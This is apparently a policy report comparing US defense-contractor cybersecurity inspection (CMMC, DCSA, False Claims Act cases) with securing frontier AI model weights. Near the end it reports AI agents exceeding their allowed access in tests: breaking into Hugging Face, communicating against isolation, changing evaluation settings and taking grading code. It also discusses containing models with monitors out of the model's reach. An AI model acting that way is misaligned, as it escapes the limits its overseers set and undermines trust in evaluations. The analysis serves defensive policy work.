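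Such investigations are rare. MORSECORP's settlement was only the ninth under the initiative in about three and a half years, and the third to focus on NIST's security requirements, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). Thousands of contractors have to meet those requirements. LOGZONE's settlement was the first that Crowell & Moring knew of in the year ending in September 2026, which was already three-quarters over.

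They are also slow: all three organizations settled more than four years after filing the disputed score. That would have given an intruder plenty of time to steal whatever the missing measures should have protected.

The penalties can look small to a company that doubts it will get caught. LOGZONE received about $682,000 under two Navy contracts and agreed to pay $507,144, double the government's restitution figure, according to Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026). Suppose a similar company could save $100,000 by leaving requirements unmet. The same settlement would outweigh that saving only if the company put its chance of getting caught above about 20 percent. Legal fees and lost business would lower that threshold, but three cases among thousands of contractors suggest a chance far below it.

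Liability may even discourage companies from looking for problems. Once MORSECORP had its consultant's report, it could no longer claim to believe its score, so an executive worried about liability might avoid commissioning such a report. Liability for recklessness limits this tactic, but recklessness is harder to prove without a report.

Penalties cannot correct an honest mistake in a company's score, but government checks can. LOGZONE's case began with a government check rather than a whistleblower. Liability works better as a supplement to regular checks than as a replacement for them, because the checks provide the evidence and make companies fear discovery.

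### What outsiders have checked at AI labs

Frontier AI developers do not file a government score for the security of their commercial model weights, so nobody can measure any exaggeration by subtracting an audited score from a claimed one. They usually describe their security instead. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that it had adopted a stricter security standard with the release of Claude Opus 4. It said it had more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights. Anthropic wrote the standard and decided for itself that it had met it.

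Outside auditors have checked some of what labs say. Anthropic and OpenAI have SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, which business customers often ask for. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on the security controls a company describes. ISO/IEC 27001 auditors examine how an organization manages information security, within a scope the organization sets. These audits make it unlikely that a lab lacks basic security management altogether.

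The public learns very little from SOC 2 audits about how well a lab protects its model weights. Companies generally share the full reports only with customers who agree to keep them confidential, so other people learn that an audit took place but not what the auditors found. A lab could also choose a scope that covers its customer service and leaves out a research cluster. The allegation against Georgia Tech shows why an assessment's scope matters as much as its result.

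Other outsiders have checked AI companies' security without being asked. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password. The database contained users' chat histories and secret keys, and DeepSeek closed it after Wiz contacted the company. That November, Wiz reported that about two-thirds of the leading private AI companies it had examined had exposed working keys or other credentials in public code.

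Wiz sells security products, and most of the companies in its second study don't train frontier models. Neither of its findings shows that anyone stole a lab's most valuable weights. But Wiz could examine these companies only from outside, and it still found elementary mistakes at companies with plenty of money and technical skill. That is a reason to doubt that skill alone makes a company's account of its own security reliable.

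The failure rates at defense contractors can't be applied to AI labs, because a frontier lab has many more security specialists than a small logistics firm and is less likely to misunderstand what multifactor authentication is for. The causes of honest error are more similar. A lab's staff can mistake a half-finished measure for a finished one, or protect the main copy of the weights and forget one that a researcher made for an experiment. The lab also has an incentive to overstate its score, because it has investors and customers to reassure.

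An outside check doesn't have to take long. MORSECORP's consultant took about 12 weeks to find that the company's score was wrong by more than 200 points. A lab is far larger, but an inspector could test a sample of its claims. If 10 of a lab's 100 listed controls don't work, an inspector who tests 20 at random has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure.

If only one control doesn't work, the same inspector has a 20 percent chance of finding it, and that control might be the one that stops an employee acting alone from exporting the weights. Inspectors should therefore test the few most important controls at every visit and sample the rest. They would also need claims more specific than "we restrict access to our weights," which could be true of almost any lab. For example, an inspector can spend an afternoon trying to disprove the claim that "no one can export a complete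 copy without a second person's approval."

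## Whether there are enough qualified and independent assessors

Outside checks require enough assessors who understand the systems they check and are willing to report bad news. The argument over CMMC has mostly been about the number of assessors, because tens of thousands of companies might eventually have needed a certificate and only about 100 firms could issue one.

### How many CMMC assessors there are

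Four months before the suspension, GAO warned that the Defense Department had no documented plan for a shortage of private assessors. Officials told GAO that they hadn't assessed this risk because it was outside the department's control, and that they hadn't known they needed to document it. If there was a shortage, they expected to waive the assessment requirement, as a January 2025 memo allowed.

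GAO replied that waivers do not fix the shortage of assessors, and that frequent waivers would undermine the program's purpose. The memo also ruled out waivers for work that requires cleared contractors, so their subcontractors would have needed certificates no matter how long they waited for an assessor. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to identify such risks and plan for them.

Meanwhile, the supply of assessors was growing fast. In December 2025, 14 firms had passed DIBCAC's assessment and were waiting for the Cyber AB to authorize them as C3PAOs, and another 14 were waiting for DIBCAC to assess them. The Cyber AB's *Statement on the Department of War's Suspension of CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) gives the July figures in the table below. The February and June certificate counts come from two compliance companies that follow the program: Elevate Consult, in *CMMC Town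 Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors*, and Summit 7, in *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren't Ready*.

| | C3PAOs | Certified assessors | Final Level 2 certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 92 | 633 | |
| February 2026 | | | 896 |
| June 2026 | | | 1,717 |
| July 2026 | 110 | More than 1,000 | Nearly 2,000 |
| August 2026 | More than 110 | More than 1,100 | About 2,000 |

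### Whether they could have assessed everyone

A common estimate is that about 80,000 companies would need a C3PAO certificate. Assessing them all over three years would mean about 26,667 assessments a year, or 267 for each of 100 C3PAOs, which is more than five a week. The workload would not fall after the third year, because the first certificates would then expire.

A C3PAO can run several assessments at once, so the number of assessors matters more than the number of firms. Each assessment needs at least two certified assessors on the team and a third to review its work. The 1,100 assessors certified by August 2026 could form about 367 groups of three. The table shows how much work each group would have if every assessor were available.

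| Assumed demand | Assessments a year | Per C3PAO (100 firms) | Per group of three, each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 companies over three years | 33,333 | 333 | 7.6 |
| 80,000 companies over three years | 26,667 | 267 | 6.1 |
| Defense Department's estimate for peak years | 16,610 | 166 | 3.8 |
| Defense Department's estimate for the second year | 2,599 | 26 | 0.6 |
| Actual pace in June 2026 | 3,348 | 33 | 0.8 |

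The department's estimates, reported in Summit 7's podcast episode *Are There Really Too Few CMMC Assessors* (2026), are lower than the others because the department expected companies to need certificates gradually, as it awarded contracts.

The podcast's hosts argue that there was never a shortage of assessors, and that too few contractors were ready for an assessment. They assume that only half of the possible teams are working and that each completes two assessments a month. On that basis, assessors could have issued 433 certificates in July 2026, but they issued 207. The hosts say July was the ninth month in a row with unused capacity.

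This result depends heavily on the assumption that each team completes two assessments a month. If each could complete only one, monthly capacity would be 216, and July would have nearly reached it. At that rate, June's 279 certificates would have required more than half of the teams to be working. Summit 7 also sells compliance services, so it has an interest in certification continuing.

Other figures support the hosts' conclusion without that assumption. In February 2026, C3PAOs had 110 assessments in progress, or roughly one per firm. Contractors obtained about 100 certificates a month between November and February but 279 in June. Monthly certificates rose much faster than the number of assessors, which suggests that many assessors had time to spare during the winter.

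The hosts overstate how many certificates contractors obtained in the first month of Phase 1. They give 575, more than the 517 the department had predicted for the whole first year, but that is apparently a running total that includes companies that had volunteered since early 2025. Even without those companies, contractors obtained about 1,350 certificates by the end of July, well ahead of the prediction.

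Others saw a shortage. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, reports experts' complaints about long waits and high fees. The consultant Trey Hodgkins told ExecutiveGov that the Pentagon needed thousands of C3PAOs to bring fees down. He said many small businesses pay $50,000 to $100,000, but this includes consultants' help with preparation, and having more C3PAOs would not necessarily make that help cheaper. Another executive estimated that only about 1 percent of 100,000 companies had the certificate they would need. The other 99 percent may have been waiting for an assessor or may not have been ready for one. DIBCAC found that only a quarter of the companies it assessed met all 110 requirements, which suggests that many were not ready.

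Demand was therefore probably the main limit up to July 2026, but the existing assessors could not have handled the full program. Even Summit 7's estimate of capacity, 433 a month, is less than a third of what the department expected to need in peak years. The hosts calculate that those years would require about 3,500 certified assessors, and that the pool would reach that size by the end of 2027 if it kept growing by about 7 percent a month, its recent rate. If it instead grew by about 58 people a month, its average from December to August, it would not reach 3,500 until early 2030. The Cyber AB expected enough capacity by the end of 2028.

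The suspension has made all these forecasts doubtful. The podcast's hosts had heard that C3PAOs were laying off assessors, and the Cyber AB (2026) told the task force that its network of firms would probably not survive another long interruption.

The department could also get more assessments from the existing assessors. The Cyber AB proposes reducing the minimum team from three certified assessors to two, one to do the assessment and one to review it. The same 1,100 people could then form 550 teams instead of 367. One person might be enough to assess a small company with a few well-documented computers, but no colleague would be there to notice what that person missed.

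Moving to the third revision of NIST SP 800-171 would temporarily limit the supply of qualified assessors, because the training and exams would need updating. Officials told GAO that this could take up to a year.

### The shortage of government inspectors

Government inspection has had a capacity problem for much longer. In 2018, GAO reported that DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, had been unable to review about 60 percent of cleared facilities in fiscal year 2016. In fiscal year 2025, DCSA completed 4,634 reviews for about 12,500 facilities. If it reviewed no facility twice, about 63 percent went without a review, a similar share to nine years earlier.

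Some of those facilities were not due for a review. Following the intervals in the guidance would take roughly 9,800 reviews a year across the 4,500 or so facilities that may hold classified material and the other 8,000. DCSA completes a little under half that number.

DCSA's 329 field staff complete an average of about 14 reviews each per year, along with their other duties. At that rate, the agency would need about 700 field staff to keep to the schedule. Hiring another 370 would be expensive but possible for a department of the Pentagon's size, so the backlog at cleared facilities results partly from a choice about how much to spend.

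The department could not solve the problem so easily for companies with CUI. If each three-person government team completed two assessments a month, the department would need about 3,300 people to assess 80,000 companies every three years. That is seven times DCSA's whole industrial security staff, which supports the Cyber AB's claim that the department could not build such a service.

The government checks that continue during the suspension reach very few companies. DIBCAC conducted 357 assessments before CMMC took effect, or about 70 a year. At that pace, a company picked at random from 80,000 would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of being assessed in a given year. DIBCAC does not pick at random, so a company with critical information faces a higher chance, but most small suppliers can reasonably expect never to have a government assessment.

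### Whether the assessors are competent

The best evidence on how carefully the system selects C3PAOs comes from the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025). Auditors reviewed the applications of 11 of the 48 C3PAOs that the Cyber AB had authorized by September 2023. Each firm had to meet 12 requirements, including background checks, insurance and an assessment of its own network. The auditors were satisfied that all 11 firms had met ten of the requirements, but they found problems with the other two:

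- The Cyber AB had no signed agreement and code of conduct for two firms. Its chief executive said the documents might have gone missing during a move to a new computer system.
- It had not verified that the quality control leads at four firms held the required certification. The chief executive said the Cyber AB did not think they needed technical skills. The department had explained this requirement to the Cyber AB but never put it in writing.
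- It had not adequately verified that any of the 11 firms had both a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead. If a firm said that these people were employees, the Cyber AB asked for their work email addresses and accepted any that matched the firm's usual format. An address that nobody had deleted after an employee left would have passed.

The auditors also watched DIBCAC assess three firms that wanted to become C3PAOs, and concluded that two should have failed because they did not meet a requirement to disable accounts after a set period of inactivity. One firm, which had two employees, had not set a period. The other had a rule for individual accounts but not for shared ones. DIBCAC's parent agency conceded the first error but disputed the second, arguing that the firm's cloud service did not allow shared accounts.

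Government assessors can therefore make mistakes too, even with auditors watching. But DIBCAC did stop some weak candidates that hoped to assess other firms. In December 2022, it found that one had not adequately implemented 23 of the 110 requirements. In early 2024, it advised against assessing another because the firm had misunderstood what CMMC required.

The inspector general made ten recommendations. When the audit came out in January 2025, the department had fully dealt with one, because the new CMMC rule required a certified assessor from outside the team to review each assessment's quality. It had agreed on action for four others. For example, the Cyber AB confirmed that it now had signed agreements from every C3PAO, and the department planned to check quality reviewers' qualifications when it reauthorized the firms.

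Five recommendations remained unresolved. The inspector general wanted the department to set up its own process for checking that C3PAOs met every requirement before they were authorized. The department preferred to rely on the Cyber AB complying with an international standard for accreditation bodies, but the Cyber AB's contract did not require this until December 2026 at the earliest. The department also declined to require the Cyber AB to check employment records. DIBCAC offered to review a quarter of its recent C3PAO assessments for the problem with inactive accounts, but the inspector general wanted it to retest every authorized C3PAO.

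This evidence doesn't prove that unqualified people have issued certificates, because the auditors examined how firms became C3PAOs, before the CMMC rule took effect, and not how well they later assessed contractors. DIBCAC could test the quality of those assessments by reassessing 50 contractors chosen at random from the 2,000 or so with certificates. It would have to allow for changes the companies had made since their original assessments. If all 50 still deserved their certificates, the department could be fairly confident that fewer than about 6 percent of certificates were wrong.

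### Whether the assessors are independent

The company being assessed chooses its C3PAO, negotiates the price and pays it. The Cyber AB presents this as an advantage over government bureaucracy, since a company can find a C3PAO in an online marketplace and hire it without filling out a government form. But a company can also use the marketplace to look for the most lenient assessor.

The Cyber AB has a similar problem because it depends partly on income from the C3PAOs it supervises. They pay it application and activation fees, while the Defense Department pays it nothing. The inspector general could not confirm that the department was overseeing the Cyber AB as their contract required, and program officials said they did not review its authorization records for accuracy and completeness.

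One conflict of interest has become smaller. The Cyber AB polices the work of individual assessors, and its subsidiary used to train and certify them. In December 2025, the Cyber AB announced that it was handing training and certification to ISACA, a separate professional association.

Practice assessments create another conflict of interest. A contractor may pay a C3PAO for one before the official assessment, and a C3PAO that explained how to fix each problem would later be judging the results of its own advice. According to Elevate Consult, the Cyber AB held a public meeting in February 2026 that covered what C3PAOs must leave out of practice assessments to stay impartial.

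The evidence on whether payment makes assessors lenient is mixed. In CyberSheath's 2026 survey, more than a third of contractors that had undergone an outside assessment had apparently not passed the first time, so assessors do sometimes fail the companies that pay them. However, only 36 of the 932 certificates in force in February 2026 were conditional. The other 96 percent went to companies that their assessors found to meet all 110 requirements, whereas 25 percent of the companies in DIBCAC's assessments met them all.

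Much of that gap probably has innocent causes. Companies usually prepare for months before they pay for an official assessment, and those that fail don't appear among the certificates. A conditional certificate also becomes final once the company meets the remaining requirements. But lenient assessors would produce the same pattern, and only independent reassessments could show how much of the gap is due to leniency.

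### Why AI labs reverse the problem

A program for frontier AI would need few assessors. Eight full-time inspectors at each of five labs would be 40 people, less than 4 percent of the number of certified CMMC assessors.

Finding people who can do the work well would be much harder. A CMMC assessor at a small manufacturer may look at a few dozen ordinary computers running commercial software they have seen at many other companies. A large training cluster has thousands of specialized chips, and the lab may have written much of the software that runs it. That software assigns work to the machines and regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, so that a hardware failure doesn't ruin the training run. A recent checkpoint may be almost as valuable to a thief as the finished model.

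To check whether one employee could export the weights, an assessor would have to trace every route by which the files could leave, including through the storage system, the checkpoints, the servers that answer customers' requests and the accounts of the cloud provider's administrators. The assessor would also need to know what normal traffic looks like, because a cluster constantly moves enormous files for legitimate reasons. Someone without experience of such clusters might accept a lab's explanation of a suspicious transfer, or waste days on a harmless one.

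CMMC's minimum qualifications don't guarantee such knowledge. They may be enough to check 110 published requirements with an official guide, but not to judge a security system that one lab designed for its own cluster. Ordinary assessors could still do much of the routine work, since a former employee's still-active account or a missing visitor log looks much the same at an AI lab as anywhere else.

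Assessors could come from several existing groups, but each has gaps.

| Group | Relevant experience | Main gap or conflict |
|---|---|---|
| CMMC assessors | Checking evidence against a fixed standard | May never have seen a large training cluster |
| DIBCAC | Government assessments that can override a C3PAO's | Small staff with thousands of contractors to cover |
| DCSA system specialists | Authorizing about 6,000 classified systems | Already overstretched, and most of these systems are very different from AI clusters |
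| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intelligence about foreign hackers; attack tests for contractors | Helps companies rather than certifying them |
| Commercial security auditors | Existing SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits at labs | Labs choose and pay them, and help set the scope |
| Private attack testers | Breaking into modern cloud systems | Usually work for the company they test |
| Engineers from AI labs, cloud companies and chipmakers | Building and running large clusters | Financial and personal ties to the industry |

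The outside auditors that leading AI companies have agreed to hire will probably have to come from the same groups. The total number of suitable people is unknown. The Cyber AB can count CMMC assessors because they all pass the same exams, but nobody can write a useful exam for assessors of AI labs until there is an agreed standard to test them on.

The NSA may be the most useful government source of expertise. Its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center already gives defense contractors free threat intelligence and scans their internet-facing systems for weaknesses. By August 2025, more than 500 participants were using its automated attack tests, according to GAO. NSA staff could suggest which routes into a lab a foreign intelligence service would try first, but they would need help from people who understand AI clusters.

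### Finding experts who are independent enough

The people who know most about large training clusters tend to work for AI labs or their suppliers. Many own shares in these companies or hope to work for them again. Cloud companies also have conflicts of interest, since the largest ones invest in AI labs or train competing models.

CMMC bars people from assessing a company they helped to prepare within the past three years, a rule that would be difficult to copy for AI labs. Barring everyone who had worked at any lab in that period would exclude most of the people with current knowledge. By the time they became eligible, the clusters they knew might be obsolete. A narrower rule could bar people only from assessing their former employer and require them to sell their shares in all AI labs. The other labs would still worry about showing their systems to a competitor's former engineer, so the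 rule would also need to restrict where assessors could work afterwards.

No single assessor needs every skill. A government official with access to classified intelligence could lead a team of two or three cluster engineers, several attack testers and some ordinary assessors for the routine checks. The engineers would explain how the system works, and the official, who has no financial interest in the industry, would sign the findings.

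Making assessors independent would be easier than finding enough qualified ones. Labs could pay fees into a government fund, and the government could choose the assessors and pay them from it, so a lab could not threaten to take its business elsewhere. The government could also appoint each team for a fixed term, such as two years, so that a harsh report would not end the contract early. This would take far less administration for a handful of labs than for 80,000 contractors.

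AI tools could reduce the expert time each assessment takes by reading through access records and settings on thousands of machines and flagging the ones a specialist should examine. The Cyber AB notes that the 2026 edition of the international standard for inspection bodies covers the use of AI but leaves the final judgment to people. An assessor who used a model made by the lab under assessment would also depend on that lab for the evidence, so teams should use another developer's model or check the results by hand.

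Recruitment would have to begin well before any checks became mandatory, because assessors who need access to secret intelligence would have to get full security clearances, and new recruits would need time inside a lab to learn its systems. A government that waited until a law took effect could find 40 people quickly enough, but many of them would be learning how the clusters work from the labs' own staff.

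## Whether passing an inspection means that a capable attacker would be stopped

Even a skilled assessor can only report whether a company meets a standard. If the standard is meant to stop ordinary criminals, a company could deserve a perfect score and still lose its secrets to a foreign intelligence service.

### What the standards were designed to resist

NIST SP 800-171, the standard behind CMMC Level 2, is a baseline for keeping information confidential. NIST started with the controls that federal agencies use on systems where a breach would do moderate harm, then dropped those that had little to do with confidentiality. The remaining 110 requirements should stop many criminals, who tend to move on to easier victims. NIST did not design them to stop a state hacking team that can spend a year targeting one company.

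NIST wrote a supplement, SP 800-172, to help defend against that kind of attacker. It has 35 further requirements, and the Defense Department chose 24 of them for CMMC Level 3, according to GAO. The supplement accepts that a skilled attacker may get in. Besides making its network harder to enter, a company is supposed to limit what an intruder can do inside it and keep operating during an attack.

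Classified systems usually start from the same moderate level of confidentiality, but a facility clearance adds vetted staff and approved rooms. Classified networks are also normally separate from the public internet, so a hacker in another country can't reach them directly and has to recruit an insider, enter the building or tamper with equipment before it arrives. This separation may be the strongest protection in either program. AI labs can't fully copy it, because their models have to serve the public.

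### How the defense programs compare with RAND's security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) started with the attackers instead. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. It drew on interviews with 32 experts to estimate how feasible each method was for five categories of attacker, then defined a security level for each category.

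| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Most the attacker would spend on one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
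| 5 | The most capable of those agencies in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND later adapted the scale to training methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes 44 ways to steal them and proposes five matching levels.

The defense programs can be placed on RAND's scale for model weights only roughly.

| Defense program | Approximate RAND level | Main reason for the placement |
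|---|---|---|
| CMMC Level 1 | 1 | Fifteen basic measures |
| CMMC Level 2 | 2 | A broad baseline, but few defenses against a determined insider |
| CMMC Level 3 | 3, with some defenses against Level 4 attackers | Constant monitoring and searches for hidden intruders |
| Facility clearance with an authorized classified system | 3 to 4 | Vetted staff and separate networks, though protection varies with the classification |

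RAND's levels don't match the defense programs exactly, because the levels describe which attackers a system can stop, while the programs mostly list measures. A company could implement every measure and still have its files stolen from a forgotten copy. RAND also recommends measures made for AI that have no equivalent in CMMC, such as letting staff use the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult.

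RAND's levels are also estimates. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals could do, but agreed much less about state attackers. An AI lab that wanted protection against foreign intelligence services would therefore be aiming for the levels supported by the weakest evidence. It would also have to start early, because some defenses at the highest level depend on how a data center is built and where its hardware comes from.

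### Breaches at defense contractors

The Washington Post reported in June 2018 that hackers working for the Chinese government had stolen 614 gigabytes of data from a Navy research contractor that January and February. The data included plans for a new submarine-launched missile. The contractor had kept it on an unclassified network, although officials said the material could be considered classified when taken together.

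The theft began within weeks of the deadline for meeting the 110 requirements. The government was not yet checking compliance regularly, so the theft is evidence about unchecked promises to comply rather than about inspections.

The best-known leaks of classified information by contractors' employees involved people the government had vetted. Edward Snowden worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, a cleared contractor, at a National Security Agency site in Hawaii. In 2013 he gave journalists a large number of secret files he had copied. Harold Martin, who also worked for Booz Allen, took classified material home over about two decades while employed by several contractors. The FBI arrested him in 2016, and he later pleaded guilty to keeping national defense information. Prosecutors did not charge him with giving it to anyone.

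Snowden took his files from the government's own systems, so a perfect DCSA review of his employer's offices would probably not have stopped him. The two cases are better evidence about background investigations than about facility reviews. An investigation can find debts, lies or foreign ties, but it can't reliably predict what an employee will do years later. In 2016, after Snowden's leaks, the government began requiring cleared companies to run insider-threat programs.

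A more recent case is closer to the problem at an AI lab, because one of the company's most trusted managers stole software files that belonged to it. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former general manager at a division of the defense contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. Over about three years, he had taken components of hacking tools that the division made for the United States and its allies, and sold them to a Russian broker.

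Outside technical assessments haven't always prevented breaches. Microsoft's cloud services for government had been through FedRAMP, the authorization program that CMMC also relies on. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. A federal review board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable.

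RAND cites earlier breaches at Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies as evidence that even organizations that invest heavily in security can fail badly. These cases show that an inspection doesn't guarantee safety, but not whether inspections make breaches less common.

### Why breaches alone can't settle the question

Breach rates alone can't show whether certification works. Suppose foreign hackers were known to have broken into 10 percent of certified contractors and 5 percent of uncertified ones. The certified companies might hold more valuable information and attract better attackers, or they might be better at noticing break-ins. Breach rates could also make certification look more effective than it is, since well-managed companies may be both more likely to get certified and harder to attack. A fair study would have to compare companies that hold similar information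 and are equally good at detecting intruders.

Public cases also leave out most of the relevant attacks. Skilled state intruders usually remain in a network for years before being discovered, according to RAND. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the most capable states had never become public. A certified company with no reported breach may therefore be secure, but it may also have avoided a breach by luck or failed to notice one.

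Some evidence from outside defense suggests that meeting a standard helps. The British government says that organizations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its basic certification scheme, make 92 percent fewer claims on their cyber insurance. But organizations that choose to adopt the controls may have been more careful to begin with.

*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) matched American hospitals that had attested to meeting federal standards for electronic health records, including security requirements, with similar hospitals that had not. The hospitals that had attested had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but the improvement did not continue the following year. Hospitals mostly face criminals rather than spies, and these hospitals attested to their own compliance, so the result is weak evidence of how an inspected lab would fare against a state.

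No published study appears to show that facility clearances or CMMC certificates reduce breaches. GAO reports that the Defense Department has acted on GAO's 2021 recommendation to develop measures of CMMC's results. But the department required certificates in few contracts before suspending the requirement, so there is little to measure.

The department could still learn something by hiring testers to run controlled attacks on its contractors. If certification reduced the share of successful break-ins from 70 percent to 50 percent, a test of 100 certified companies and 100 similar uncertified ones would probably detect the difference. The department could start cheaply by comparing the results of certified and uncertified contractors in the automated attack tests that the National Security Agency already runs.

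### AI that can break into a hardened network

Attackers' abilities can also change while a certificate is still valid. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the test network in its hardest simulated attack so far (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The models did so without human help in every run they completed.

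The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had left a weakness for the models to find in earlier tests, but not in this one. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

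| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

AISI said the two Astra models had formed hypotheses, run experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its previous simulations. Models had improved quickly. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI simulation of a small, weakly defended network, and it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

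Several conditions made the December test easier than a real attack on a well-defended company. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists most of them:

- AISI had turned off the safeguards that limit the models' help with hacking.
- The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding.
- AISI had disabled one of the operating system's built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation.
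- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

Because of that mistake, the models in effect began with a foothold inside the network but no passwords. However, AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling," according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A larger budget or a human expert steering the model might produce better attacks.

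AISI didn't assess the network against the 110 requirements, so the test can't show that a company with a CMMC certificate would be breached for $168. The network would have failed an assessment, because CMMC requires companies to be able to detect and respond to incidents, and nobody was there to do either. The test is stronger evidence about preventive measures. A company that relies mainly on well-configured software for its security should not expect that software to hold off the best AI models for long.

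The result also casts doubt on the assumption in RAND's scale that more capable attacks need more people and money. By cost and time alone, the median GPT-6.2 Astra run fits RAND's lowest category, an amateur with several days and $1,000. The comparison is imperfect because an amateur can't get that model without safeguards. OpenAI rates the model "Critical," the highest category in its risk framework for cyberattacks, and offers the less restricted version only to approved security users.

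Those restrictions may delay attackers for less time than a three-year certificate lasts. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best models at hacking by 6 to 10 months, and a later evaluation found smaller gaps. It is uncertain whether open-weight models will match the latest jump as quickly. If they do, a contractor certified today could face attackers with similar tools well before its next assessment.

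In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports that in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges but none of the "Elite" ones. That result predates GPT-6.2 Astra, but it is a reason not to assume that AI can already break through every defense.

Attacks still tend to exploit ordinary mistakes. Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that the agency said none of the weaknesses involved were new. The NCSC believes AI is reducing the margin for error at organizations that neglect basic security. This makes a baseline inspection more useful than before, even though passing one is weaker evidence of safety against the best attackers. A company that takes a month to install an important update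 now runs a greater risk than it did when attackers had to do more of the work themselves.

### When the intruder is the lab's own model

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

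OpenAI's own systems were also affected. According to the company, five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. These intruders were models that OpenAI had started and given computers to use.

Alexander Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. In September, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

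Neither facility clearances nor CMMC was written for an intruder that is itself an AI model. A facility clearance rests largely on judgments about whether people have told the truth about themselves, whom they owe money to, and whether a foreign government could put pressure on them. None of that applies to a model. A lab also has to keep running a model it distrusts in order to test it, so it can't suspend the model as a company could suspend an employee.

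Some of CMMC's technical requirements would apply to AI models. They cover both users and programs acting for them, so an assessor could check whether a model's account has more access than its task requires. Logs and limits on outgoing data would also help, provided the model can't change them. Restricting a model is hard because it may need to write and run code to do its job, and the same abilities could help it get around a restriction.

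An inspection of an AI lab would therefore need requirements that the defense standards lack. The inspector could ask whether a model under test can reach the internet, other agents or any copy of its own weights, and whether someone can stop it quickly. The inspector should also ask whether the people or programs watching the model are on a system it can't reach. A lab might meet all 110 CMMC requirements without a good answer to any of these questions, because a CMMC assessor would have no reason to ask them.

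These measures would also help against human thieves. If a model in a test environment can't copy the weights, a hacker who takes over that environment probably can't either.

### Adding attack tests to inspections

Kirsten Davies argues that compliance is not security, which is also a reason to have specialists, known as a red team, try to break in. CMMC requires such tests only at Level 3, and DCSA's ordinary security reviews focus more on whether companies follow the rules.

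A recent American exercise shows what attack tests can add to inspections. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, attacked a government services organization and a water utility at the same time, with their permission. At one organization, the security team found the first malicious program and took the affected machines offline, in one case within two minutes. At the other, nobody responded, and the testers read the security team's email to find out whether anyone had noticed them. Thousands of false alarms had hidden the real ones, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026).

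Both organizations had a security operations center, so an inspector with a checklist could have marked that requirement as met at each. A good inspector might have noticed the pile of unread alarms, but the attack showed conclusively what it meant. The better team responded quickly, but the testers still eventually reached the most sensitive systems at both organizations.

Exercises also give staff practice. *Train as you fight* (2026), a CyberScoop commentary by Ian West and Keith Gologorsky, argues that government agencies need realistic exercises because checklists and response plans alone don't reveal how people will act during an attack. At an AI lab, an exercise could show whether the engineer on duty overnight has the authority to shut down a cluster that is earning money, and whether they would be willing to use it.

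In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) propose a regime in which the government would inspect high-risk developers and run its own independent attack tests. They expect it to provide more security than a program for government suppliers or an industry certificate, both of which would rely on outside audits and regular scans for weaknesses. Their ranking is an informed judgment, not a measured result, and is based on interviews and on case studies of seven compliance programs in other industries.

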